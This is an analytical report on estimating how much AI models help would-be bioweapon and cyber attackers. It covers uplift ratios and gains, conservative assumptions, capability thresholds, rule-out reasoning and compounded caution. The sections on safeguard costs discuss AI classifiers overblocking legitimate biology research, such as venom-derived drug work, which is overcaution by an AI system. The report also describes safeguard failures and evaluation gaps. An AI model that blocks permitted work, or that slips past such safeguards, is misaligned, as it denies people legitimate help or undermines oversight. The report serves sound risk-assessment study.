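# Revising conservative assumptions in estimates of how much AI models help dangerous actors

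## What an uplift estimate is, and which assumptions count as conservative

In the study of AI risk, uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with an AI model and what the same person could achieve without it. Models give uplift to programmers and doctors too, but developers and governments mostly estimate it for harmful tasks, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Before releasing a new model, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI try to estimate how much it would help someone do these things. The estimate affects whether they release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

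Nobody can observe uplift directly. Attacks are rare, attackers do not take part in studies, and evaluators cannot ask a test group to build a weapon. Every estimate therefore relies on assumptions, and first estimates usually use cautious ones. Analysts can replace some of these when better evidence arrives, which can lower or raise the estimate.

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a group in which the model works alone, so that evaluators can tell whether the human contributes anything or just passes on the model's output. Participants work on a proxy task, a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. In one exercise for Anthropic, biologists with help from a model had to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Evaluators also have to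 work to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, because a badly prompted model looks weaker than it is.

The baseline is what the comparison person has instead of the model, such as the internet, an older model, or one that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body, records that in May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other tools then available to the public. Fixing the baseline at one year helps show cumulative gains. If each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor, every advance could look small while the attacker's total ability grew. But a fixed year also credits a new model with help that free tools may already give. Measuring marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what exists without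 it, therefore requires a current baseline.

An uplift figure is not yet a risk figure. To get from one to the other an analyst needs a risk model, a calculation that combines the number of attackers, their chances at each step, the model's help and the harm; the Centre for the Governance of AI has published one for bioterrorism. In its barest form the sum looks like this:

extra harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

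Even this leaves something out, because a helpful model might also tempt more people to try.

Most developers base their safeguards on capability thresholds rather than on such a sum. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. According to the Forum, thresholds set in terms of risk itself are hard to apply reliably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the logic as if-then, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain ability, stricter safeguards follow. Four thresholds come up often, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The wording of Anthropic's two follows its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The wording of OpenAI's two combines the general definitions in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* with the biological ones that the Forum collected.

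- CB-1 (Anthropic): the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 (Anthropic): the model can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon of that kind.
- High (OpenAI): the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.
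- Critical (OpenAI): the model could open routes to severe harm that did not exist before. In biology, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole work without a human.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. These ratings depend heavily on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much.

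### Relative and absolute uplift

Building a weapon takes many steps, and all of them have to succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that because the chances of success at each step multiply, an unskilled person's odds remain extremely low even with help planning. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%.

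If a model raises the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 80%, the whole chain succeeds with a chance of 0.8³ × 0.5⁴, or 3.2%. Relative uplift, the ratio of the two success rates, is 4.1. Absolute uplift, the difference between them, is 2.4 percentage points. Now suppose there is also an eighth step, a piece of physical work that has a 5% chance of success and that the model doesn't help with.

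| Chain | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps | 0.78% | 3.2% | 4.1 | 2.4 points |
| The same, plus an eighth step at 5% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 4.1 | 0.12 points |

The eighth step divides both success rates by twenty, which leaves the ratio unchanged and cuts the gain to a twentieth. Success rates rise fourfold in both rows, so an official who goes by the ratio might demand the same safeguards for both. An official who counts attacks would see 24 extra successes per thousand attempts in the upper row and about one in the lower. The ratio can also be low when the gain is large. A model that raises attackers' success rate from 40% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.5, yet it adds 200 successes per thousand attempts.

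Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and allows comparison between tasks that use different units. Another advantage, visible in the table, is that steps the model does not affect cancel out. An evaluator who has tested only the three assisted steps can therefore estimate the ratio for the whole chain without knowing how hard the other steps are. To estimate the gain, the evaluator would need to know the difficulty of those other steps too.

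However, the ratio is unreliable at both ends of the scale. It becomes infinite when the unaided person has no chance of success, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give such a result the highest level of scrutiny. That seems sensible as a warning, but the ratio is infinite even if the chance of success rises only from zero to one in a thousand. An infinite ratio can also arise by luck. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, a control group of ten people will have no successes about 60% of the time.

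The ratio of assisted to unassisted scores also has a ceiling, because no score can exceed 100%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on the rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.53, against a threshold of 2.8. The scores measure the quality of written plans, not the chance of success, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. If the control group had scored above 36%, even perfect plans could not have reached the threshold. As free tools improve, control groups score higher, and a fixed threshold becomes harder and eventually impossible to reach.

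The gain is therefore the number to use when estimating expected harm, and the ratio is one input to it. Small gains can still be harmful. With 100 attempts, a gain of 0.12 percentage points means 0.12 extra successful attacks on average, which few people would dismiss if each attack could start a pandemic.

The chain is a simplification because it allows only one try at each step, whereas a patient attacker may try again. With two independent tries per step, the chance of completing a step rises from 50% to 75%, and the unaided chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 13%. Olvera gives reasons to doubt that retrying is so easy: biological materials perish, testing adds danger and delay, and a secret laboratory cannot call a repair service. Still, anyone who quotes the multiplication should say what counts as one try.

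### What makes an assumption conservative

A conservative assumption is a value that an analyst chooses under uncertainty so that any error is more likely to overstate risk than understate it. Suppose the evidence suggests that a novice has a 20% to 60% chance of completing some step, with 40% as the best guess. A realistic assumption is 40%, stated with its range, while a conservative one might be 55%.

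An upper bound is stronger than a conservative estimate, because the true value cannot exceed it. For a chance of success, 100% is an upper bound, but 55% is not, because the true chance could be 58%. The distinction matters most when the estimated risk is reassuringly low. If the estimate is tolerable with every input at its upper bound, then the true risk is tolerable too, provided that the calculation has left nothing out. When the inputs are only conservative, a tolerable estimate means that the true risk is probably tolerable.

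A safety margin is added later, when deciding how to act on the estimate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept its cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) strict enough to stop some harmless ones, and called this "a wider safety margin". The filters' strictness does not change the estimate of what the model can do. Everyone can also see this kind of margin and debate it. Caution inside the inputs is harder to spot, and a decision-maker who does not know about it may add a margin for a risk the estimate already accounts for.

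Statisticians use "conservative" in nearly the opposite sense, for a method that is less likely to report an effect and more likely to understate it. For example, when a study tests many hypotheses at once, they often apply the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one. This is good practice in most research, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can hide a real danger in a safety study, where overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to report results both with and without such corrections.

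The two senses give very different estimates for the trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the assisted group scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. A statistician who is conservative about claiming an effect would use the bottom of that range, 50%, and get a ratio of 2.0, while a risk analyst who is conservative about danger would use the top, 76%, and get 3.0, which is over the threshold. Both ratios hold the control group's score fixed at 25%. From here on, "conservative" has the risk analyst's meaning.

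### Where the assumptions enter

An estimate can include conservative assumptions at six points. At each point, one choice tends to overstate risk and another tends to understate it.

| Place | A choice that leans high | A choice that leans low |
|---|---|---|
| The model's test performance | Count the best of several attempts by a version without safeguards | Count a refusal as an inability |
| The person using it | A patient, well-funded user who notices the model's mistakes | A user who gives up at the first setback |
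| The steps it does not help with | Leave them out, or assume that they succeed | Assume that they stop every novice |
| The number of attackers | Everyone with a motive and the means makes an attempt | Only as many people try as history records |
| The alternatives | Without the model, the attacker has only old tools | Free models already give all the same help |
| The safeguards | They fail, or do not exist | They stop every misuse |

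The last row separates a model's raw risk from its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are counted.

Whether a choice is conservative or accurate often depends on another assumption. Anthropic scored some long virology tasks by the best of five attempts. A model that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed at least once in five 97% of the time, so this method can greatly overstate the model's reliability. A user benefits from the 97% rate only if they can recognise which attempts are good. Anthropic's testers of Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Best-of-five scoring is therefore close to realistic for an expert and conservative for a novice.

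Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims for a realistic user, the sort of team that might be found among actual threats. Its example of a well-resourced team for CB-2 has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Unlike "a sophisticated actor", this description is specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

In biology, the third row causes the sharpest disagreement. Olvera holds that nearly every laboratory step depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench and rarely write down, and that a model cannot supply it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply in effect that safety assessments which rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses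 to make an explosive. How far a case from chemistry applies to living organisms is debatable, but "the model does not help here" is still an assumption, and an estimate that wrongly relies on it understates risk.

### Hard cases

The definition is hard to apply when an assumption raises the estimate of what an attacker can do but lowers the estimate of what the new model adds. Suppose that novices complete a task 40% of the time with a new model, and that a comparison group completes it 10% of the time with an older free model. The ratio is 4 and the gain is 30 percentage points. A cautious analyst then assumes better prompting for both models, on the grounds that real attackers will prompt more cleverly than the test participants did. The success rate rises to 60% with the new model and 40% with the free one, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and the gain to 20 points.

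The assumption is conservative for estimating the total danger in a world with both models, but not for estimating the marginal risk of releasing the new one. An assumption can be called conservative only after someone has named the figure that the decision rests on and traced how the assumption affects it.

Relative and absolute uplift can also move in opposite directions. If a skilled attacker with a 90% chance at each step replaces the novice in the seven-step chain, the unaided chance of completing it is 48%. A model that raises three of the steps to 95% increases this to 56%. The ratio is about 1.2, down from 4.1 for the novice, while the gain is 8.4 points, up from 2.4. Assuming a skilled attacker is therefore conservative for an analyst who reports the gain, because it raises the estimate, but it lowers the estimate for one who reports the ratio. Skilled attackers are also scarcer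 than novices, so even the larger gain may lead to fewer additional attacks.

A precaution meant to reveal a model's full ability can end up reducing it. Evaluators test a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the training that makes it refuse, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1 and found that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic judged this too rare to affect the conclusions significantly. Anthropic also noted that some of the model's scientific failings, such as overoptimistic plans and invented figures, may be more pronounced in that version. To the extent that they are, a test that looks conservative understates how well the ordinary model would advise someone who got past its safeguards.

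Assumptions without numbers are the hardest to classify. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Both statements fit the definition of a conservative assumption better than that of a safety margin, because each fills a gap in knowledge about the model with the more dangerous possible answer. They resemble safety margins in that their purpose is to trigger safeguards. Because neither statement is a measurement, an analyst who copies "has CB-1 capabilities" into a risk model as an established fact is mistaking a precaution for evidence.

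## Why first estimates assume the worst: when a capability cannot be ruled out

When Anthropic treats a model as having passed CB-1 without being sure that it has, it relies on a short argument that other developers also use:

1. Tests for dangerous abilities are imperfect, so a model may be more dangerous than its results suggest.
2. Missing a dangerous ability would cost far more than raising a false alarm.
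3. So unless the tests put a model clearly below a capability threshold, its developer should treat it as above.

A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below the threshold. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a major industry safety report from 2026, which found that several leading developers had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

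### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the ordinary level. ASL-3 adds classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also adds stronger security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use the weights to run the model without any safeguards. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

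Anthropic made part of that decision before it had the evidence. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. But that model had improved on some proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected its successors to come near the threshold soon. It therefore decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to get practice running them.

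Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It called ASL-3 a precaution, said it was still evaluating whether the model needed it, and left open a return to ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was similarly tentative about whether a novice could use the model to make something like COVID, saying in a press report reproduced on Longterm Wiki that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible."

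OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. OpenAI's wording is easier to mistake for a test result than Anthropic's, because High refers to a level of ability and ASL-3 to a set of safeguards.

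### Can an imperfect test rule anything out?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives three reasons why it is hard to estimate real-world help from strong test results. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests use proxy tasks. We cannot tell from these reasons whether the tests overstate or understate the danger. Brent and McKelvey worry that flawed tests reassure people too much. A critic could reply that a test based on written plans leaves out laboratory work and so exaggerates the danger.

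The rule-out argument rests only on the weaker claim that the model might be above the threshold. This seems to make the argument apply too broadly. No test is perfect, so a developer could make that claim about any model, including plainly harmless ones.

Developers can rule out a dangerous capability with an imperfect test if the model falls far enough below the threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 0.635 on one long virology task, where 0.8 would have counted towards ASL-3, and experts who questioned it at length found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.

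Tests that are easier than the real task are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. A model that cannot help someone write a workable plan is unlikely to help them carry one out, but a model that can help with the plan may still be useless with the lab work. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and that an easy test would be passed by 90% of models above the threshold and 60% of models below it. If the new model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 6%, while a pass raises the chance only to 27%.

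As models improve, they pass the easy tests, so developers can no longer use those tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. But passing them provides little evidence that the models are dangerous. On a set of virology questions with images, every Claude model that Anthropic tested beats the human expert score of 22.1%, including models it considers weak enough for ASL-2. Anthropic now reports the score only to follow the trend. Similarly, in its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability. In such cases, a developer's inability to rule out a capability may reflect the limits of its tests more than what the model can do.

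### How much more does a miss cost?

The case for caution starts with how much harm a pandemic can do. The Institute for Progress, which Anthropic cites, puts the total harm of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimates that even a 1% annual chance of an equally damaging event could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

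Severity alone doesn't settle the matter, though. What counts is severity multiplied by the difference that the model makes to the chance of a catastrophe. Assume for simplicity that the safeguards work perfectly. They are then worth having if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, d is how much such a model would raise the annual chance of a catastrophe if it had no safeguards, H is the harm from one catastrophe, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block.

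If H is $16 trillion and p is 10%, the safeguards are worth up to $160 million a year when d is one in ten thousand, but only up to $160,000 when d is one in ten million, which might not pay for the staff who maintain them. Developers use the rule-out argument because they lack a good estimate of risk, but the claim that a miss costs far more than a false alarm already relies on a rough estimate.

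Anthropic thinks even a modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, and it is open about how uncertain the increase is. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company places the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and says its own staff debate the size of the risk and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. This uncertainty may not matter much for a decision about one set of filters, because p × d × H exceeds C over a wide range of guesses, but it matters more when the safeguards get expensive.

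The main drawback of assuming the worst is that safeguards block legitimate research. In a post about the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter can't easily distinguish that kind of research from an attempt to make a poison, and a stricter filter will block more of the research.

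In 2025 Anthropic could answer that its classifiers blocked only a narrow range of information, affected little legitimate traffic and added moderate computing costs. It also exempts some users it has vetted. By February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. But the restrictions have since grown. thezvi, who generally favours caution, describes the classifiers that came with Mythos 5 as "draconian" and as covering everything biological. Even if that is an exaggeration, C is higher than when Anthropic first made the argument, so the 2025 estimate of C cannot justify the current filters.

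Another reason for caution is that a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but can't undo a pandemic. Anthropic, for example, said that it might lift ASL-3 for Opus 4. This argument is weaker if the developer never goes back to check whether the safeguard is needed.

### Treating doubt as a yes

The last step turns uncertainty into a yes-or-no answer, so a model with a 5% chance of being above the threshold can end up with the same label and safeguards as a model with a 95% chance. gentic.news, a site that covers AI, suggests intermediate warning levels that would call for some action on weaker evidence.

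According to the same article, there is also a bias in the opposite direction. Because tests measure so little of what the thresholds describe, developers tend to conclude that a model has not crossed them. The article's main example is Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed above CB-1 but below CB-2 while deploying protections for both. If that reading is right, a model is treated as having crossed the lower threshold when the evidence is uncertain, but not the higher one. The rule-out argument does not justify this difference. If anything, it should apply more strongly to CB-2, where the possible harm is greater.

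The best reason for a yes-or-no answer is that a company needs one by the release date. Anthropic observed in 2025 that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side it is on. If the company temporarily assumes the worst, it can release the model with safeguards and keep testing. That seems to me a reasonable justification for a temporary assumption, but it doesn't justify keeping the assumption after testing has stopped.

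### Why the strongest models get the least direct testing

Uplift trials with people largely stopped for the most capable models. According to the February risk report, Anthropic first runs automated tests on a new model and compares the results with those of earlier models. If the new model is about as capable as Opus 4 or more so, it gets ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic considers the more expensive uplift trials only if the model falls below that level, to find out whether ASL-2 would be enough.

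Assuming the worst is a sensible way to choose safeguards. The trials take days of participants' time and need experts to grade the results. Anthropic was very unlikely to remove the safeguards from Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February, whatever a trial showed, so a trial would have been a poor use of money.

As a way of learning how much the models help people, it works badly. Anthropic's February summary has one set of results for Opus 4.6, standing for the models under ASL-3, and another for Sonnet 4, standing for those under ASL-2. Where another model had scored higher, or Anthropic had not run the test on the model in question, it substituted the highest score it had. The results came from these models:

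| Test | Results listed for Opus 4.6 | Results listed for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Extended questioning by biosecurity experts | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| First long virology task | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Second long virology task | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 |
| Virology questions with images | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 3.7 |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 |

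Only the top two rows cover tests in which people worked with the model. In those rows, the results listed for Opus 4.6 come from a model that Anthropic had released nine months earlier, while Sonnet 4, the weaker model, has its own results. Taking the highest available score is a conservative choice for the automated tests, but it cannot make up for a trial with people that Anthropic did not run with Opus 4.6.

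The gap did not affect Anthropic's own conclusion much. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", based on the weaker models' limited abilities and the stronger models' safeguards. How much Opus 4.6 would have helped a novice hardly matters if the safeguards hold, but it is very important for predicting what would happen if they failed, or if another company released an equally capable model without them.

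Anthropic has since tested its top models with people again, but mostly for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, describes several of these human-run evaluations. An occasional trial with novices on the newest model would fill the gap at CB-1, even if it left the safeguards unchanged.

### From "not ruled out" to "treated as reached"

In September 2025 Anthropic still described the Opus 4 decision as it had originally, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. In February 2026 it wrote that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold, and that it was highly uncertain about this. By then the threshold had changed. The version that applied to Opus 4 covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The newer version, which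 became CB-1, is harder to meet as written, because it covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The language became firmer in the spring. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". The gentic.news account of the system card for the next major model, Mythos 5, omits "likely" and reports that the model met CB-1.

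Statements that a model has reached CB-1 come mainly from people summarising Anthropic's documents. Anthropic itself moved from saying it could not rule out CB-1 to treating it as reached, which is a smaller step than claiming a model has those capabilities. An August news story on Webull about the new risk report describes the company as acting as though its models had crossed CB-1. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 still presented this as a precaution. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

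Some new evidence did accompany that step. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time, and that it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. This makes it more likely that the model is above CB-1, but the evidence is about experts, who can catch the model's mistakes, while CB-1 concerns people with basic training.

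For other models, Anthropic relied on comparison. In May it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and in July it judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5. If Opus 4 might be above the threshold, then so might any model that is at least as capable, but a comparison like this can't show that the other model actually is above it. If the chance that Opus 4 was above the threshold was 30%, the chance for a more capable successor is at least 30%. It could well be 90% by now, given how much the models have improved, but the comparison alone isn't enough to establish that.

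The August risk report seems to have added little on this point. thezvi writes that it repeats the evidence from the Mythos 5 system card and cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. That figure doesn't worry him much, since AI speeds up almost all intellectual work. He would worry about a model that lets people do things they previously could not do at all. None of this evidence compares novices who have a 2026 model with novices who do not.

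The risk ratings that the August report raised include the one for known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic moved from very low in February to low. This does not prove that the models had crossed CB-1, because the rating also depends on the safeguards, and the same report disclosed a serious gap in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters against biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse.

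## How several cautious assumptions together overstate risk

Treating a model as above a threshold is a single cautious assumption. A risk model needs an assumption for each uncertain factor, and if every factor is set too high, the errors multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article on how American agencies regulate cancer risks, gives an example. Suppose an estimate is the product of five independent factors, and the assessors set each one at twice its expected value (the average of possible values, weighted by likelihood). The estimate comes out 32 times too high, even though most people would consider doubling one uncertain number ordinary prudence.

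### Four factors at their 95th percentiles

Cautious analysts often use the 95th percentile of an uncertain quantity as an input, meaning the value that the quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A hypothetical risk estimate has four independent factors: attempts per year, the share of attempts that get through the planning, the share of those that get through the practical work, and the harm per success. For each factor, the analyst has a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a 95th percentile three times as large.

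Assume also that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a factor is as likely to be at least three times its median as to be at most a third of it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the rest takes six steps:

1. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. For each factor that distance is ln 3, or 1.099, so the standard deviation σ is 1.099 / 1.645 = 0.668.
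2. Setting all four factors at their 95th percentiles gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the median of the product. Call this the stacked figure.
3. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The logarithm of the product therefore has a variance of 4σ² and a standard deviation of 2σ.
4. The true 95th percentile of the product lies 1.645 × 2σ above the middle. That equals 2 ln 3, so the true 95th percentile is 3², or 9 times the median.
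5. The stacked figure lies 4 × 1.645σ above the middle. Dividing by 2σ gives 3.29 standard deviations, which is about the 99.95th percentile.
6. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e raised to half the variance. Half of 4σ² is 0.892, so the mean of the product is about 2.4 times its median.

An analyst who meant to leave a 5% chance of underestimating the risk has left a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The stacked figure is 9 times the intended 95th percentile and 33 times the mean. A safeguard's value depends on the expected harm it prevents, so a filter that looks worth $160 million a year based on the stacked figure would be worth about $5 million based on the mean.

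Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the general effect, also known as "creeping safety", in which setting every input at some high percentile puts the result at a higher one. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares two measures of it. One is the ratio of the stacked figure to the true value at the intended percentile, which is 9 in the example. The other is the percentile the stacked figure actually reaches. Cullen examined five published analyses as well as simple products, and found that the effect is dramatic in some cases and much smaller in others.

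The overstatement is small when one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty. If one factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median and the other three have 95th percentiles only 1.2 times theirs, multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives about 17 times the median estimate, while the true 95th percentile is about 10 times the median. Correcting the three minor factors would hardly be worth the effort.

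Replacing every cautious value with a median would overcorrect. In the example, the product of the medians is 1, but the mean is 2.4 because rare high values raise the average. Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same point with two competing estimates of a cancer risk. If 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being right and 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the more likely one.

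Lognormal factors suit numbers of attackers, amounts of harm and small probabilities, but not a step with a 50% chance of success, because tripling that chance would put it above 100%. Cautious assumptions still compound in such cases, but less strongly. In the seven-step chain from the start of this report, assuming 60% instead of 50% at every step makes the result 3.6 times as high.

### When the factors rise together

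The calculation relied on independence. If one factor turned out higher than expected, the analyst had no reason to revise the others. Now let every pair of factors have a correlation r, measured on their logarithms, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The sum of n logarithms then has n variances plus n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to rσ². Its variance is σ²(n + n(n − 1)r), and the true 95th percentile of the product, as a multiple of the median, is

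3^√(n + n(n − 1)r)

With four factors, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | True 95th percentile | Mean | Percentile that the stacked figure of 81 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2.4 | 99.95th |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4.2 | 99.5th |
| 0.5 | 32 | 9.3 | 98th |
| 1 | 81 | 35 | 95th |

If the correlation is 1, the stacked figure is exactly what the analyst intended. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly doubles the true 95th percentile. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI misuse, so we can't say exactly how much a stacked estimate overstates the risk.

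Shared error is one likely cause of correlation. If the experts who estimate each step all underrate how far a model can replace practical experience, their estimates will be too low for every step. Tests that share a flaw would have the same effect.

Differences in attackers' skill also affect both the central estimate and the range. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%. But the skilled half complete all four steps 66% of the time and the unskilled half almost never do, so the true success rate is 33%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of about five, even though none of them is too low.

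*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn developers' differing thresholds into common ones. Its biological risk model accounts for the correlation between steps by defining the chance of success at each step among attackers who have completed the earlier ones. It also sets separate chances for different types of attacker. In the example, the remaining attackers' chances at the four steps are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to the correct 33%. An evaluator who recruits a fresh group for each step would measure 50% four times and get 6%. The paper's cyber model ignores this kind of correlation, and for biology the paper leaves open whether experts who estimate the chances one by one really take the dependence into account.

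Some factors are negatively correlated. Skilled attackers are scarce, so when the number of attackers is large, their chance of success is low. An analyst who combines the number of novices with the success rate of experts assumes more experts than exist. With two factors and a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives a true 95th percentile of 3, while stacking the two cautious values gives 9.

### When the attacker can choose a route

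An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of successive steps also assumes that the attacker has to follow one particular path. Suppose an attacker can complete a step in two ways, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so an attacker who tries both succeeds 19% of the time. With three such ways, the chance of success is about 27%.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to two stages of a biological attack, acquisition and delivery. They argue that a model with a single route at each stage gives only a lower bound on the chance of success, to the extent that an attacker can substitute one route for another. If both stages had two routes like those above, the single-route model would understate the chance of completing the whole chain by a factor of 1.9², or about 3.6.

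The 19% figure assumes that the attacker has the resources for both attempts and that the two failures are unrelated. If both routes require a laboratory skill that the attacker lacks, trying the second adds little to the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues say that experts still dispute how many workable routes exist, and that the number probably depends on who the attacker is.

Leaving out a route can overstate how much the model helps while understating the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, and the model raises one of them to 30%. An attacker who tries both goes from 19% to 37%, a gain of 18 percentage points and a ratio of 1.9. An analyst who knew only about the assisted route would report a gain of 20 points and a ratio of 3. If the missing route were instead at a step the model doesn't help with, adding it would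 nearly double the overall gain without changing the ratio.

### Cancer regulation

For years, American cancer regulators combined several cautious assumptions in a single risk estimate. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the maximum individual risk, it also assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. When it had results from several strains of animal, it used those from the most sensitive strain. For one dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000, and standard procedure would have used the highest.

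*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) measured how much cautious assumptions together overstated risk at 141 sites in the Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous waste. The EPA's conservative values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean values did. With mean values, over 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the agency could choose whether to require one.

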